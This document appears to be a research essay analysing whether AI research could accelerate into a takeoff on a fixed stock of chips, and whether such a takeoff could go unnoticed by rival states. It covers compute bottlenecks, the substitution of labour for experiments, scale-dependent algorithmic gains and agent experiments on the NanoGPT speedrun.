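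The rate of efficiency progress may be the most useful thing for an outside observer to measure. In Tadepalli's model, learning the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about a takeoff, more than learning all the other inputs together. A takeoff occurred in 85% of the fifth of draws with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the fifth with the slowest. Anyone can track the price of running a released model, but the rate that matters most is the one for models a laboratory uses internally, and outsiders would normally learn it only if the laboratory told them.

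### Limits of the argument

On this argument, a takeoff could stay hidden even if the chips were visible. A rival could have watched the initial stock of chips grow for years, and might still see new construction, while most of the AI progress came from software. Forethought holds hardware fixed only to find out what software could do alone, and thinks continued growth in hardware would make a takeoff more likely.

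The acceleration would also have to end. For any fixed stock of chips there is presumably a best possible set of algorithms, and r would fall to zero as developers approached it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this limit is far away. They estimate that language models learn very roughly 100,000 times less efficiently than people, assuming that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations while growing to adulthood and that training a future model to match it would take about 10^29. Both numbers are speculative, and algorithms could probably become more efficient than the brain. But progress would start to slow as soon as r dropped below 1, and it is hard to tell from the historical data how soon that would be.

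## Whether research could accelerate with a fixed supply of experiments

The condition r > 1 does not account for experiments. When the supply of chips is fixed, progress also depends on how easily researchers can substitute for experiments, which economists call the elasticity of substitution between the two. A standard equation gives the maximum speed of research for a given elasticity.

### How scarce experiments limit speed

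Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks, sets out the objection with an equation that economists normally use for factories:

R = [αL^ρ + (1−α)E^ρ]^(1/ρ)

R is the pace of research, L is research labour (human or AI) and E is experiment compute. All three start at 1. The weight α, between 0 and 1, measures how much labour matters at the start. The exponent ρ measures how well one input replaces the other, and the elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1−ρ). When ρ is below 0, σ is below 1 and the inputs are complements, so a shortage of either holds research back.

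Suppose that E stays at 1 while the AI workforce grows. A large number raised to a negative power is close to zero, so if ρ is negative the labour term shrinks towards nothing as L rises. What remains is

R = (1−α)^(1/ρ)

and no number of researchers can push the pace above it. With α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4, the ceiling is 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7 times the original pace. The table shows how quickly research approaches the ceiling as labour grows, again with α = 0.5.

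| ρ | σ | Pace with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With 100,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | none |

According to Davidson, estimates of ρ from other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between 2 and 100. The value of −0.4 comes from American manufacturing, and Epoch AI's writers used it to argue that a software-only surge would soon end.

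The choice of α matters too. If a laboratory spends its money efficiently, each input's weight equals its share of research spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models. With α at one third, the ceiling falls from 5.7 to 2.8 for ρ = −0.4, and from 32 to 7.6 for ρ = −0.2.

Research can still make a good deal of progress when its speed has a ceiling. In the earlier equation for software progress, with λ = 1 and β = 0.5, software would improve about 13-fold in the first year if it had been improving 2.5-fold a year when research speed jumped to the 5.7-fold ceiling. After a little under two years, software would be 32 times better, and the growing difficulty of finding ideas would have brought its growth rate back to where it started. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that a takeoff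 could run into a severe shortage of experiments and still improve software a great deal on existing chips.

Over a longer period, the ceiling is decisive. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) worked out when software progress would keep accelerating with fixed hardware. If σ is above 1, r > 1 is enough. If σ is below 1, acceleration continues only if ideas become easier to find as software improves. They consider it fairly implausible that ideas would become easier to find, because a fixed staff of human researchers could then set off an intelligence explosion without help from AI.

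When σ is exactly 1, there is no ceiling, but scarce experiments still weaken the feedback loop, so research accelerates only if r exceeds 1/α, where α is labour's weight. If labour and experiments have equal weights, r must exceed 2. This is equivalent to halving r and keeping the threshold at 1, which is in effect what Forethought did when it cut its range for r from 1–4 to 0.5–2. If labour's weight is one third instead, the original range falls to about 0.3–1.3, which is mostly below the threshold.

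### Evidence from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure σ in AI research itself. They collected annual data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations. Their method relies on prices. When compute becomes cheaper relative to staff, a laboratory that wants to keep its costs down will use more compute per employee, and the size of the shift reveals how easily one replaces the other:

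ln(E/L) = constant + σ · ln(wage/price of compute)

If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute and the laboratory responds by using 2% more compute per employee, σ is 2.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ in two ways. The compute version counts every unit of research compute equally. It gave a σ of 2.58, so researchers and compute would be strong substitutes and there would be no ceiling. The frontier version assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, so it counts how many runs of that size the laboratory's research compute could support. It gave a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

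Both versions start from the same history. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, yet laboratories spent a growing share of their research budgets on it. Buyers who spend a larger share of their budget on a product as it gets cheaper are substituting it for something else, in this case labor. But the largest training runs also grew, so the cost of one frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. For example, if the price of a calculation halves while the largest run becomes ten times bigger, a frontier-sized experiment costs five times as much. A laboratory that spends a growing share of its budget on something that keeps getting more expensive probably can't do without it.

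Whitfill and Wu repeated the estimates with different samples and assumptions.

| Sample or method | σ, compute version | σ, frontier version |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 | 0.13 |

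They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but the estimate of 0.89 makes the finding of strong substitutes less secure than the headline figure suggests. It is below 1, so a change in how they calculated the price of compute was enough to turn substitutes into weak complements. Even then, the implied ceiling would be high, around 300 times the original pace with equal weights, and the margin of error includes values above 1.

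The frontier version has a more basic problem, which is that Whitfill and Wu had no annual data on research compute and assumed it was always one third of training compute. This assumption fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments, so only changes in headcount determine σ. They warn that this estimate could be badly wrong. The one-third ratio comes from a press report on OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that final training runs took only a tenth of research compute, which suggests a very different split. A constant error in the ratio would not affect σ, but a change in the ratio over the decade would.

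Other parts of the data are also rough. The headcounts include sales and operations staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. All the labour was human, and the data don't show what happens when a workforce grows a thousandfold in a year or its members become much more capable.

Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which version is right. The compute version uses better data, but if it described research correctly, adding the size of training runs to the regression should have made no difference. Instead, it changed the answer completely. These estimates therefore don't establish whether experiments limit research, but they show that the answer depends on whether small experiments are informative about large models.

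Tadepalli uses a central value of 0.61 for σ, with a range from 0 to 0.83, to represent substitution between research tasks. He took this value from an Epoch AI model of automation across the economy, so it is not an independent estimate of the need for experiments.

### Cheaper experiments and better researchers

Davidson thinks the ceiling calculation overstates the compute objection. One of his replies is that the ceiling applies only if the number of experiments is fixed, but in a takeoff only the number of chips is fixed. If better algorithms halve the compute needed to train a model of a given capability, the laboratory can run twice as many experiments on such models. Labour and experiments then grow together, and research speeds up in proportion whatever the value of ρ.

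How far this rescues the takeoff depends on how much of each efficiency gain carries over to experiments. Suppose that when software improves by 1%, the number of useful experiments rises by g%. If the inputs are complements, the slower-growing one eventually sets the pace, and the condition for continued acceleration becomes

r > 1/g

When g = 1, this is the original condition and compute is no obstacle. When g = 0.5, r has to be above 2. When g = 0, as in the frontier version, no value of r is high enough. Much of the disagreement between Davidson and the sceptics is about the value of g.

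A sceptic can answer that g is close to zero, because the experiments that matter are nearly as large as the largest training runs. Better algorithms do not let a laboratory run more of these experiments, since it uses the same algorithms to make its largest models more capable. Davidson replies that researchers may be able to learn from smaller and smaller experiments. He adds that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen considerably over ten years. If such experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did.

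This is good evidence against the most extreme version of the objection, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one. Laboratories hired rapidly over the same decade, which may have offset the shortage. The leading laboratories also acquired a growing share of the world's chips, so their supply of near-frontier experiments may have fallen less than the world's, or not at all.

Davidson also argues that the economic estimates of ρ are poor guides to AI research. They typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas a takeoff would change it by several orders of magnitude. The estimates also tend to be higher over longer periods. The economist Chad Jones has suggested that firms need time to invent production methods that suit a new mix of inputs. A factory might take years to reorganise around a sudden influx of workers, but Davidson thinks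 fast AI researchers could reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks.

The estimates also consider only an increase in the number of workers, leaving out any improvement in their ability. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a laboratory were as good as its best. The median answer was six times, slightly above the 5.7-fold ceiling for ρ = −0.4, even though the laboratory would have no more chips than before. The survey is weak evidence because it consists of only eight guesses.

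Davidson also finds it implausible that the maximum speed-up would be below 10 even with trillions of superintelligent researchers, who could generate better ideas, run smaller experiments, stop failing experiments early and optimise every part of the training process. Manufacturing has no close equivalent to running a smaller experiment. He infers that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, based on his own judgement and conversations with AI researchers. He concedes that a sceptic could accept a low maximum speed.

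His last argument is that progress can take several routes. In the equation, the scarcest input limits the pace of research, but a laboratory needs only one route that avoids the shortage. It could improve scaffolding, for instance, or have its models generate better training data. However, each route may produce only one of the short growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues expect, so the laboratory would have to keep finding new routes to sustain a takeoff.

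Overall, Davidson estimates a 10 to 40% chance that software progress could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. On his preferred range for ρ, limited compute would do little to prevent a smaller gain, such as a hundredfold one, because the early part of a takeoff is roughly similar at −0.2 and at 0, although the table shows a threefold difference in pace once labour has grown a thousandfold.

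### Limits to parallel research

Even a laboratory with plenty of chips could not speed up its research without limit by adding researchers. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a factory that makes robots. However many engineers join the team, the factory's productivity will not double in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, usually over several rounds. In standard growth models, some effort may be duplicated, but enough researchers can still make progress arbitrarily fast.

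In an AI experiment, some calculations must wait for earlier ones to finish. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments side by side, but only faster chips or better methods shorten each one. Researchers also have to avoid duplicating work, learn from one another's results and combine their findings. AI systems have advantages here, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs immediately. But copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots. Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

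Trammell calls the tools for dividing and recombining research "parallelization technology", and the outcome depends on how fast it improves. If it keeps up with the growth of the AI workforce, the usual condition for a takeoff still holds. If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than technology in general, an explosion still occurs, but a slower one. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation raises the growth rate only once. Historical estimates of r cannot distinguish these cases, because past research teams were rarely large enough to reach the limit. Trammell has no measurement of his own and says hardly anyone has studied the question.

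Unlike a laboratory that is short of chips, one that is waiting for experiments to finish, or for its AI researchers to coordinate, gains little from building more data centres. Limits to parallel research could therefore slow a takeoff, giving rivals more time to notice it, without making it any more visible.

### How much AI has to help

Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to know σ by asking how strong the whole loop is at present. Their test multiplies three quantities, and acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1:

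return to research × gain in research effort per unit of capability × gain in capability from efficiency > 1

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Across past models, the index rises by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute, or about 4.5 points for each doubling. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as doubling compute. The middle quantity must then exceed 1/6.5, which means that each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by at least 15%.

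A doubling of efficiency makes models 4.5 points better, and that improvement has to roughly double research effort to bring about the next doubling. They estimate that it currently falls short. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported that they were about four times as productive with Claude Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so a doubling of efficiency would raise research effort by a factor of only about 1.5.

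The 9% figure is probably too high for the period it covers. Cunningham and colleagues think staff very likely overestimated their productivity gains, and research output rises by less than staff productivity because research needs more than labour. The comparison also combines a productivity figure for one model with the index score of another.

The 15% threshold is just as uncertain. It assumes that efficiency triples each year, and a different rate can reverse the conclusion. At the highest rate they cite for the whole training process, 10 times a year, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7%, below the 9% observed. At the lowest rate, 1.5 times a year, the threshold would rise to about 42%. They also found no data on how laboratories divide spending between staff, experiments and AI researchers, and they would need this data to measure the growth of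 research effort properly. Efficiency gains that depend on the size of the training run may also not have the same effect as compute.

Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to rise. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and a two-year average does not show any recent increase in the gain per point. If all of the fourfold gain had come with the last 8 of the 16 points, the recent gain would be about 17% per point, above their threshold. They therefore do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

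A shortage of experiments would have the opposite effect. With ρ = −0.4 and equal weights, a 1% increase in research labour initially raises output by 0.5%. After labour has grown tenfold, the same increase raises output by 0.28%, and after a thousandfold, by only 0.06%. The loop could cross the threshold as AI becomes more useful, then fall back below it as experiments run short. A single reading above 15% would show that progress was accelerating at that moment, but not how long the acceleration would last.

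### What AI agents did with a research budget

In July, METR (2026) tested what AI systems would achieve if a laboratory gave them money and chips, which surveys of staff cannot show. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Contributors had cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. METR started six AI models from the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds and let each spend up to $10,000 over five days on its own running costs and on experiments.

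To compare agents with people, METR used interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's assessment of past records to estimate that each 1% improvement takes people about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500. An agent's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which it achieves as much as people would for the same money. The agent is better value than people below that budget and worse value above it.

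GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, as their apparent gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300, and the best two, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, made training about 1.5% and 1% faster. The newer models kept improving past a few thousand dollars of spending, but each doubling added only a similar small gain, so people overtook them. The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the ideas from Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 good enough to adopt, but described most of the changes as "fiddling with knobs".

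The dollar figures depend heavily on the estimate of human costs. If a 1% improvement costs people $10,000, Opus 4.8's horizon rises from $3,300 to $14,400, and if it costs $1,000, the horizon falls to $120. The size of the gains is more informative, because after five days with up to 32 chips they equalled one or two typical human contributions, which is far short of automated research.

How the agents used their chips matters more for the dispute over compute. Experiments made up roughly 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, and GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of its solution. One contributor METR interviewed had set about 18 records with roughly $3,000 of chip time, or about $170 each. An agent that used its full budget spent thousands of dollars on experiments for a gain of similar size. METR partly blames its own set-up, which gave the agents constant access to the chips and little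 reason to economise, but it does not think a more efficient set-up would have greatly increased the largest gains.

The contributor's remark that "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute" fits Davidson's view that good researchers can manage with few experiments. The agents' results show that AI systems still lacked that skill in July. A workforce of such agents would need a great many chips and still find mostly small improvements.

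This result cannot be extended directly to leading laboratories. A NanoGPT run takes less than two minutes, so experiments use far less compute than tests on a large model, and people may well run short of ideas before compute. METR tested agents working alone, whereas laboratories combine them with human researchers. The starting record already included some improvements by AI, which left fewer easy gains. OpenAI also released a successor to GPT-5.5 the same month.

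### The experiment that would settle it

Past prices and small contests cannot replace a direct test. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute, and compare their progress. Some teams would get more researchers, some more chips, and some more of both. If extra researchers help much more when teams also get extra chips, the two are complements.

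Doubling the inputs would not be enough to tell different values of ρ apart. With equal weights, doubling labour alone raises the pace of research by 33% if ρ is −1 and by 41% if ρ is 0. Normal differences between teams would easily hide that gap, although extra labour can at most double the pace if ρ is −1 and has no such limit if ρ is 0. With a thousand times the labour, the pace would be about 2 times the original if ρ is −1 and 32 times if ρ is 0. No laboratory can hire a thousand times as many people for an experiment, but it can run more AI agents. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour as a cheaper substitute for human labour. They also suggest a still cheaper option, a survey asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the compute or both. The survey would have the same problem as the experiment because it asks only about doubling.

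Trammell proposes a related test, in which increasingly large groups of agents work on one problem, such as NanoGPT, for a fixed period. This would show how many agents can work on a problem before they start to duplicate one another's work, and whether better coordination tools change that number. The period is fixed because ideas become harder to find as a project advances, and in a longer test that effect would be hard to separate from the limits to working in parallel.

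A convincing experiment would combine these designs by holding experiment compute fixed while the AI workforce grew from ten agents to ten thousand, then repeating the comparison with more compute and with stronger models. If progress levelled off with fixed compute and resumed when chips were added, experiments would be the limit. If stronger agents kept making progress on the same chips, the main argument that a takeoff would be visible would fail. Outside researchers could run this experiment on models the size of NanoGPT. Testing whether the winning ideas also improve the largest models would require training large models with them, and only a few companies have the chips to do that.

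## Whether better algorithms depend on larger training runs

A scale-dependent improvement is an algorithmic gain that is large only in large training runs. Such an idea may beat the alternatives in small experiments and still be of little use to a laboratory that lacks the compute for a large enough run. Even researchers who never wasted an experiment could find mainly improvements that need larger runs than their chips allow. If most progress is scale-dependent, a takeoff will eventually need new hardware.

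### Progress at small and large scale

In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated from hundreds of language models that algorithms had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which innovations produced this gain. Like earlier researchers, they compared methods by the compute each one needs to reach the same performance, but they allowed the result to vary with the size of the training run.

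Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern language model and swapped its components for older ones, one at a time. Every swap changed efficiency by less than a factor of two, and most by much less. If the separate gains multiplied, four of the changes would together have improved efficiency 3.55-fold, but they improved it only 1.33-fold. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T because the parts around it don't fit. Testing components one at a time therefore exaggerates what each contributed.

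Next they trained two kinds of model at many sizes. One was the LSTM, a leading design for language models before 2017, and the other was the Transformer, which replaced it. In both cases the error falls as a power of compute:

error above the minimum = constant × compute^(−α)

The minimum is the part of the error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer, so the Transformer's advantage grows with the size of the run. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The fitted curves imply that each tenfold increase in compute slightly more than doubles the advantage. A Transformer with 2017-style components had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's 0.093, so the smaller changes since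 2017 seem to help about equally at any size of run.

The other scale-dependent improvement was a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. Under a rule that Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, a laboratory with 100 times more compute would make its model about 29 times larger and use only 3.5 times more data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow equally, which in this case means about tenfold each. The gain from switching to the newer rule rises with scale. Under Gundlach and colleagues' formula, it is 3.7-fold for a typical notable model of 2023 and about 18-fold for a run nearly 80 times larger.

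| Change | Estimated efficiency gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 times |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 times |
| All other changes included | 2.6 times |
| Total | about 3,360 times |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. In very small runs, the total gain could be only about 20-fold. Cunningham and colleagues put progress at 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times a year at the frontier. A tenfold gain takes almost six years at the small-scale rate, compared with two and a half at the frontier rate. A later revision of Gundlach and colleagues' paper lowers the frontier rate to 2.1 times a year between 2012 and 2023. A 20-fold gain in small runs over that period would be about 1.3 times a year. In both versions, more than half of the progress does not occur in small runs.

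These numbers are extrapolated a long way. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts in training), and the runs were tens of thousands of times smaller than a typical notable run of 2023. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total gain would range from 485 to about 36,000 times, even with the measured results at the small end held fixed. Researchers also spent years learning to scale up Transformers but put little effort into scaling LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might do better. The finding that scale-dependent changes dominate holds under these variations, but the annual rates are much less certain.

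The dependence could also be stronger than Gundlach and colleagues estimate. They treat mixture-of-experts, a design in which only part of the model processes each word, as a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from August 2026, cites two studies in which this gain grows with compute. The studies agree on little else, with one reporting a 7-fold gain and the other a 20-fold gain, in runs of different sizes.

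The largest gap in the evidence concerns reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which Forethought thinks probably caused the greatest single leap in AI performance of recent years. This method strengthens whatever the model did in its successful attempts, so it can't improve a model that is too small to succeed at all. It may well work better at scale, but nobody has measured whether it does. Estimates of progress across the whole training process cannot fill the gap. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates this progress at a factor of about 6 a year, with a range from 1 to 50, but it had to assume the same rate at every scale because there was too little data to test for a difference.

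### Capability with a fixed training run

Most models of takeoff multiply algorithmic efficiency by compute, so a doubling of either has the same effect. In symbols, with C for capability, A for algorithmic efficiency and T for training compute:

C = A · T

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation would affect the economy, uses such a product and concedes that it misses differences between scales. If the product were right, better algorithms could substitute for chips indefinitely. Cunningham and colleagues think Gundlach's results rule it out, and in an appendix they write down the opposite extreme:

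C = min(A, T) · T

Here "min" means the smaller of the two numbers. Better algorithms raise capability only while A is below T. Suppose T is fixed at 100. Raising A from 10 to 100 lifts C from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A again, to 1,000, leaves C at 10,000, because the smaller number is still 100.

| Algorithmic efficiency (A) | Capability with T = 100 | Capability with T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
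| 100 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

At the ceiling, capability equals T². A laboratory whose algorithms have reached the ceiling would therefore get a hundredfold gain from ten times as much compute, while a laboratory with A at 10 would get only a tenfold gain. The first laboratory would have a strong reason to buy chips, and a rival counting those chips would underestimate how much they increased its capability.

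The units in this model are arbitrary, so we can't use it to judge whether today's laboratories are near the ceiling or far below it. The measured pattern is also less severe than the modelled one. At the scale of training runs in 2017, the Transformer was already about 77 times as efficient as the LSTM, so the switch would have been an enormous improvement even if training runs had never grown after that year. A scale-dependent gain is one that changes with compute, and it can be very large at the scale a laboratory already has.

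In a software-only takeoff, training runs would stay near the size of today's largest, not the size of Gundlach and colleagues' small models. The small-scale rate of 1.5 times a year is therefore a doubtful forecast for such a project, and it could be too low, since new designs may help much more in large runs.

It could also be too high. Much of the measured progress comes from old discoveries becoming more valuable as training runs grow, and this would stop as soon as the runs stopped growing. Gundlach and colleagues use a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers to show how much the measured progress depends on the comparison. The models' efficiency gain grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but stays at twofold when measured against ordinary Transformers, because the example includes no new inventions. On a fixed stock of chips, all progress would have to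 come from new inventions, and Gundlach and colleagues found that only two inventions accounted for most of the gains over about a decade.

Forethought pictures algorithms as lying in separate pools, each of which opens when training runs reach a new size. The newest pool is the least explored, and nobody knows how much it contains. A large AI workforce might find a great deal in it without any new chips. Scale dependence can therefore lower or raise an estimate of software-only progress, because past progress at fixed compute was slower than people thought but is also a worse guide to what researchers would find at today's scale. The second point is speculative, but it means that Gundlach's result is not a simple argument against a software-only takeoff.

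A company could also increase the size of its largest run without adding chips. If it uses only a tenth of its research compute on final runs, as OpenAI apparently did in 2024, it could make its final run about ten times larger by temporarily diverting compute from experiments. In the extreme model, that would raise the ceiling a hundredfold. But the company could do this only once, and its researchers would have almost no compute for testing ideas in the meantime.

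### Innovations that needed few chips

The evidence looks different when we consider how much compute researchers needed to make their discoveries. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 innovations used in the initial training of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models from Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each innovation, he added up the computation used in the original publication's experiments and estimated the capacity of the hardware.

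Barnett then asked how many of the 36 would have been possible under a strict limit. About half would have fitted within the compute that trained GPT-2. About half could also have been done on hardware no more powerful than eight H100 chips, which fit in a single server. Nine used negligible computation, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and could be checked without a full training run. Some of these still needed many chips for a short time. The tests of ZeRO, a method for spreading a model over many processors, ran on hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s. He concluded that American export controls on AI chips were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states.

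The computation used to develop algorithmic innovations has grown about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed almost none. If this continued, a typical innovation in 2028 would need hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. Many universities would not have that much, but a laboratory with the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, like OpenAI, could run hundreds of such projects at once on a small part of its hardware.

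Barnett's list gives each innovation equal weight, whereas Gundlach and colleagues found that most gains came from very few. Half of the list took little compute to discover, but that matters much only if the same is true of the most important innovations. It is true of the Transformer, which contributed more than everything else in Gundlach's analysis put together. Its inventors used one machine with eight chips of a 2016 design, and by Barnett's estimate all the experiments in their paper took about 4 × 10^19 operations, which a single H100 could repeat in about a day. The most scale-dependent improvement on record therefore took hardly any compute to discover, although it needed large training runs to reach its full value.

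Barnett's figures leave out a lot of research that a real project would have to do. He counted published experiments, but not the failed attempts or earlier work behind them. He also left out innovations at companies that keep their methods secret, and everything that happens after initial training. On the other hand, researchers with plenty of chips probably used more than they needed.

### Discovering an improvement and trusting it

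Of these omissions, the compute needed to confirm that an idea still works in a large model bears most directly on scale. Barnett notes that this confirmation often takes much more compute than the original experiments, and that only some of the publications on his list include it. A laboratory about to commit most of its chips to one training run for several months has to know whether a new method will help at that size, and a successful test on eight chips is not enough to show this.

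Small experiments can mislead, as they did with the rule for balancing model size and data. Later researchers traced the error in Kaplan's version partly to the small size of the models behind it. Forethought cites a study that found a similar problem with data filtering, the removal of poor-quality text before training. Filtering improved small runs, but the benefit shrank as compute grew, until it was better to keep all the text. The opposite mistake is harder to notice. An idea that does slightly worse in small runs might do better in large ones, but a laboratory that tests ideas only in small runs would discard it before learning this.

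A laboratory could get round this by testing an idea at several small sizes to see whether its advantage grows. Gundlach and colleagues did this, and their final experiments took three days on eight chips that were already several generations old. The same approach could pick out promising scale-dependent ideas with very little compute. It would not show how much they would help, as the range from 485 to 36,000 illustrates, so the laboratory would have to confirm the best few in larger runs.

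A leading laboratory can confirm promising ideas on the chips it has, at least up to the size of its present training runs. This would take time and displace other experiments, but would not require new construction. A small secret project without access to a large cluster could collect promising ideas for years without knowing which ones to trust.

### Research aimed at smaller runs

Past progress may have favoured large runs because researchers were looking for methods that suited them. Cunningham and colleagues point out that while compute was growing quickly, laboratories had good reason to prepare for next year's larger runs. Methods that improved small runs were less valuable because those runs would soon be obsolete. If compute stopped growing, or if a government told its AI researchers to improve as fast as possible on the chips they had, the incentive would reverse. Economists call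 this effect of incentives on research directed technical change. Academic laboratories already do some work on methods for small runs because they cannot afford large ones. Barnett similarly thinks strict limits on compute could shift research towards methods that need less of it.

There is some evidence that effort aimed at small runs is effective. In the NanoGPT speedrun, which keeps the hardware size fixed, participants made training roughly 30 times faster between May 2024 and March 2026. At the frontier rate of 2.5 times a year, the speedup over those 22 months would have been a little over fivefold. Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 2.5 times a year for GPT-2 is also hard to reconcile with slow progress at small scale, since training a model to that level takes only a small run today.

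This shows that the slow historical rate of progress at small scale is not necessarily fixed, but it is not yet good evidence about a takeoff. The contest measures time, so entrants can improve their results by using the chips better as well as by finding methods that learn from less computation. The starting point left a lot of room for improvement, and the target is a fixed, modest level of performance on one kind of text. A takeoff would require models that can do things no earlier model could, from a training run no larger than the last one. Nobody has pursued that goal for long, because until now it has always been possible to make the run larger.

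A laboratory could test the reply by having one team, human or AI, spend a year or two improving results at a fixed size of training run, while another team worked with runs that grew at the usual rate. If only the second team kept making gains, progress would depend on scale even when researchers were trying to avoid it. If the first team kept improving at a similar pace, the past pattern would mostly reflect what laboratories had chosen to look for. The runs would have to include reinforcement learning and be large enough to matter, since a result from 29-million-parameter models would leave the same doubt about extrapolation.

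A cheaper step would be to extend Gundlach and colleagues' comparison. Developers could train models of several sizes using methods from different years, then measure both what the models can do and how well they predict text. Such a study would show how strongly recent gains depend on scale, which is why Cunningham and colleagues ask for efficiency estimates at multiple scales. It would not show whether researchers could have found other gains if they had looked for them.

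### Consequences for visibility

If scale dependence is strong and researchers cannot find a way around it, a takeoff has to include a hardware build-up. The project would need larger training runs to benefit from its AI researchers' discoveries, and it would outgrow its existing chips fairly soon. Training compute for notable models has grown about 4.1 times a year. At that pace, a laboratory that could enlarge its final run tenfold by giving up experiments would need more chips after about 20 months, and in a takeoff it would presumably want to move faster.

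Even if better algorithms depend strongly on scale, their discovery would leave little trace. A project could accumulate them in its existing buildings, then gain far more from its next data centre than it had from earlier ones. An outside observer would see the construction but would have no way to know which algorithms would run there. Scale dependence would therefore make a takeoff easier to notice, but its size would be no easier to judge.

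If better algorithms depend only weakly on larger training runs, or if researchers find methods that work with small runs, a leading laboratory could do both the research and the training in its existing data centres, where a rival already expects to see heavy use. The computing power needed for any given capability would also fall over time, so smaller facilities would be enough, and how large a facility a state can conceal would matter more each year.

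The evidence so far best fits something in between. In the initial training of language models, the gains from better algorithms appear to depend heavily on scale. But finding those algorithms has taken little compute, and the laboratories most likely to start a takeoff already have the chips to use many of them. Scale dependence therefore matters more for how far a takeoff could go before construction became necessary than for whether it could begin unseen. How far it could go depends on how much remains to be found at the present size of training runs, which no experiment has yet measured.

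## How much computing power a state could hide

If a takeoff needed more chips, a state that wanted to keep it secret would have to hide them from its rivals. How many it could hide depends on the traces a data centre leaves and how thoroughly others search for them. Much of the research on this comes from people designing international agreements on AI, who want to know whether a country could break one unnoticed. Even without an agreement, a government could use many of the same detection methods to estimate a rival's compute.

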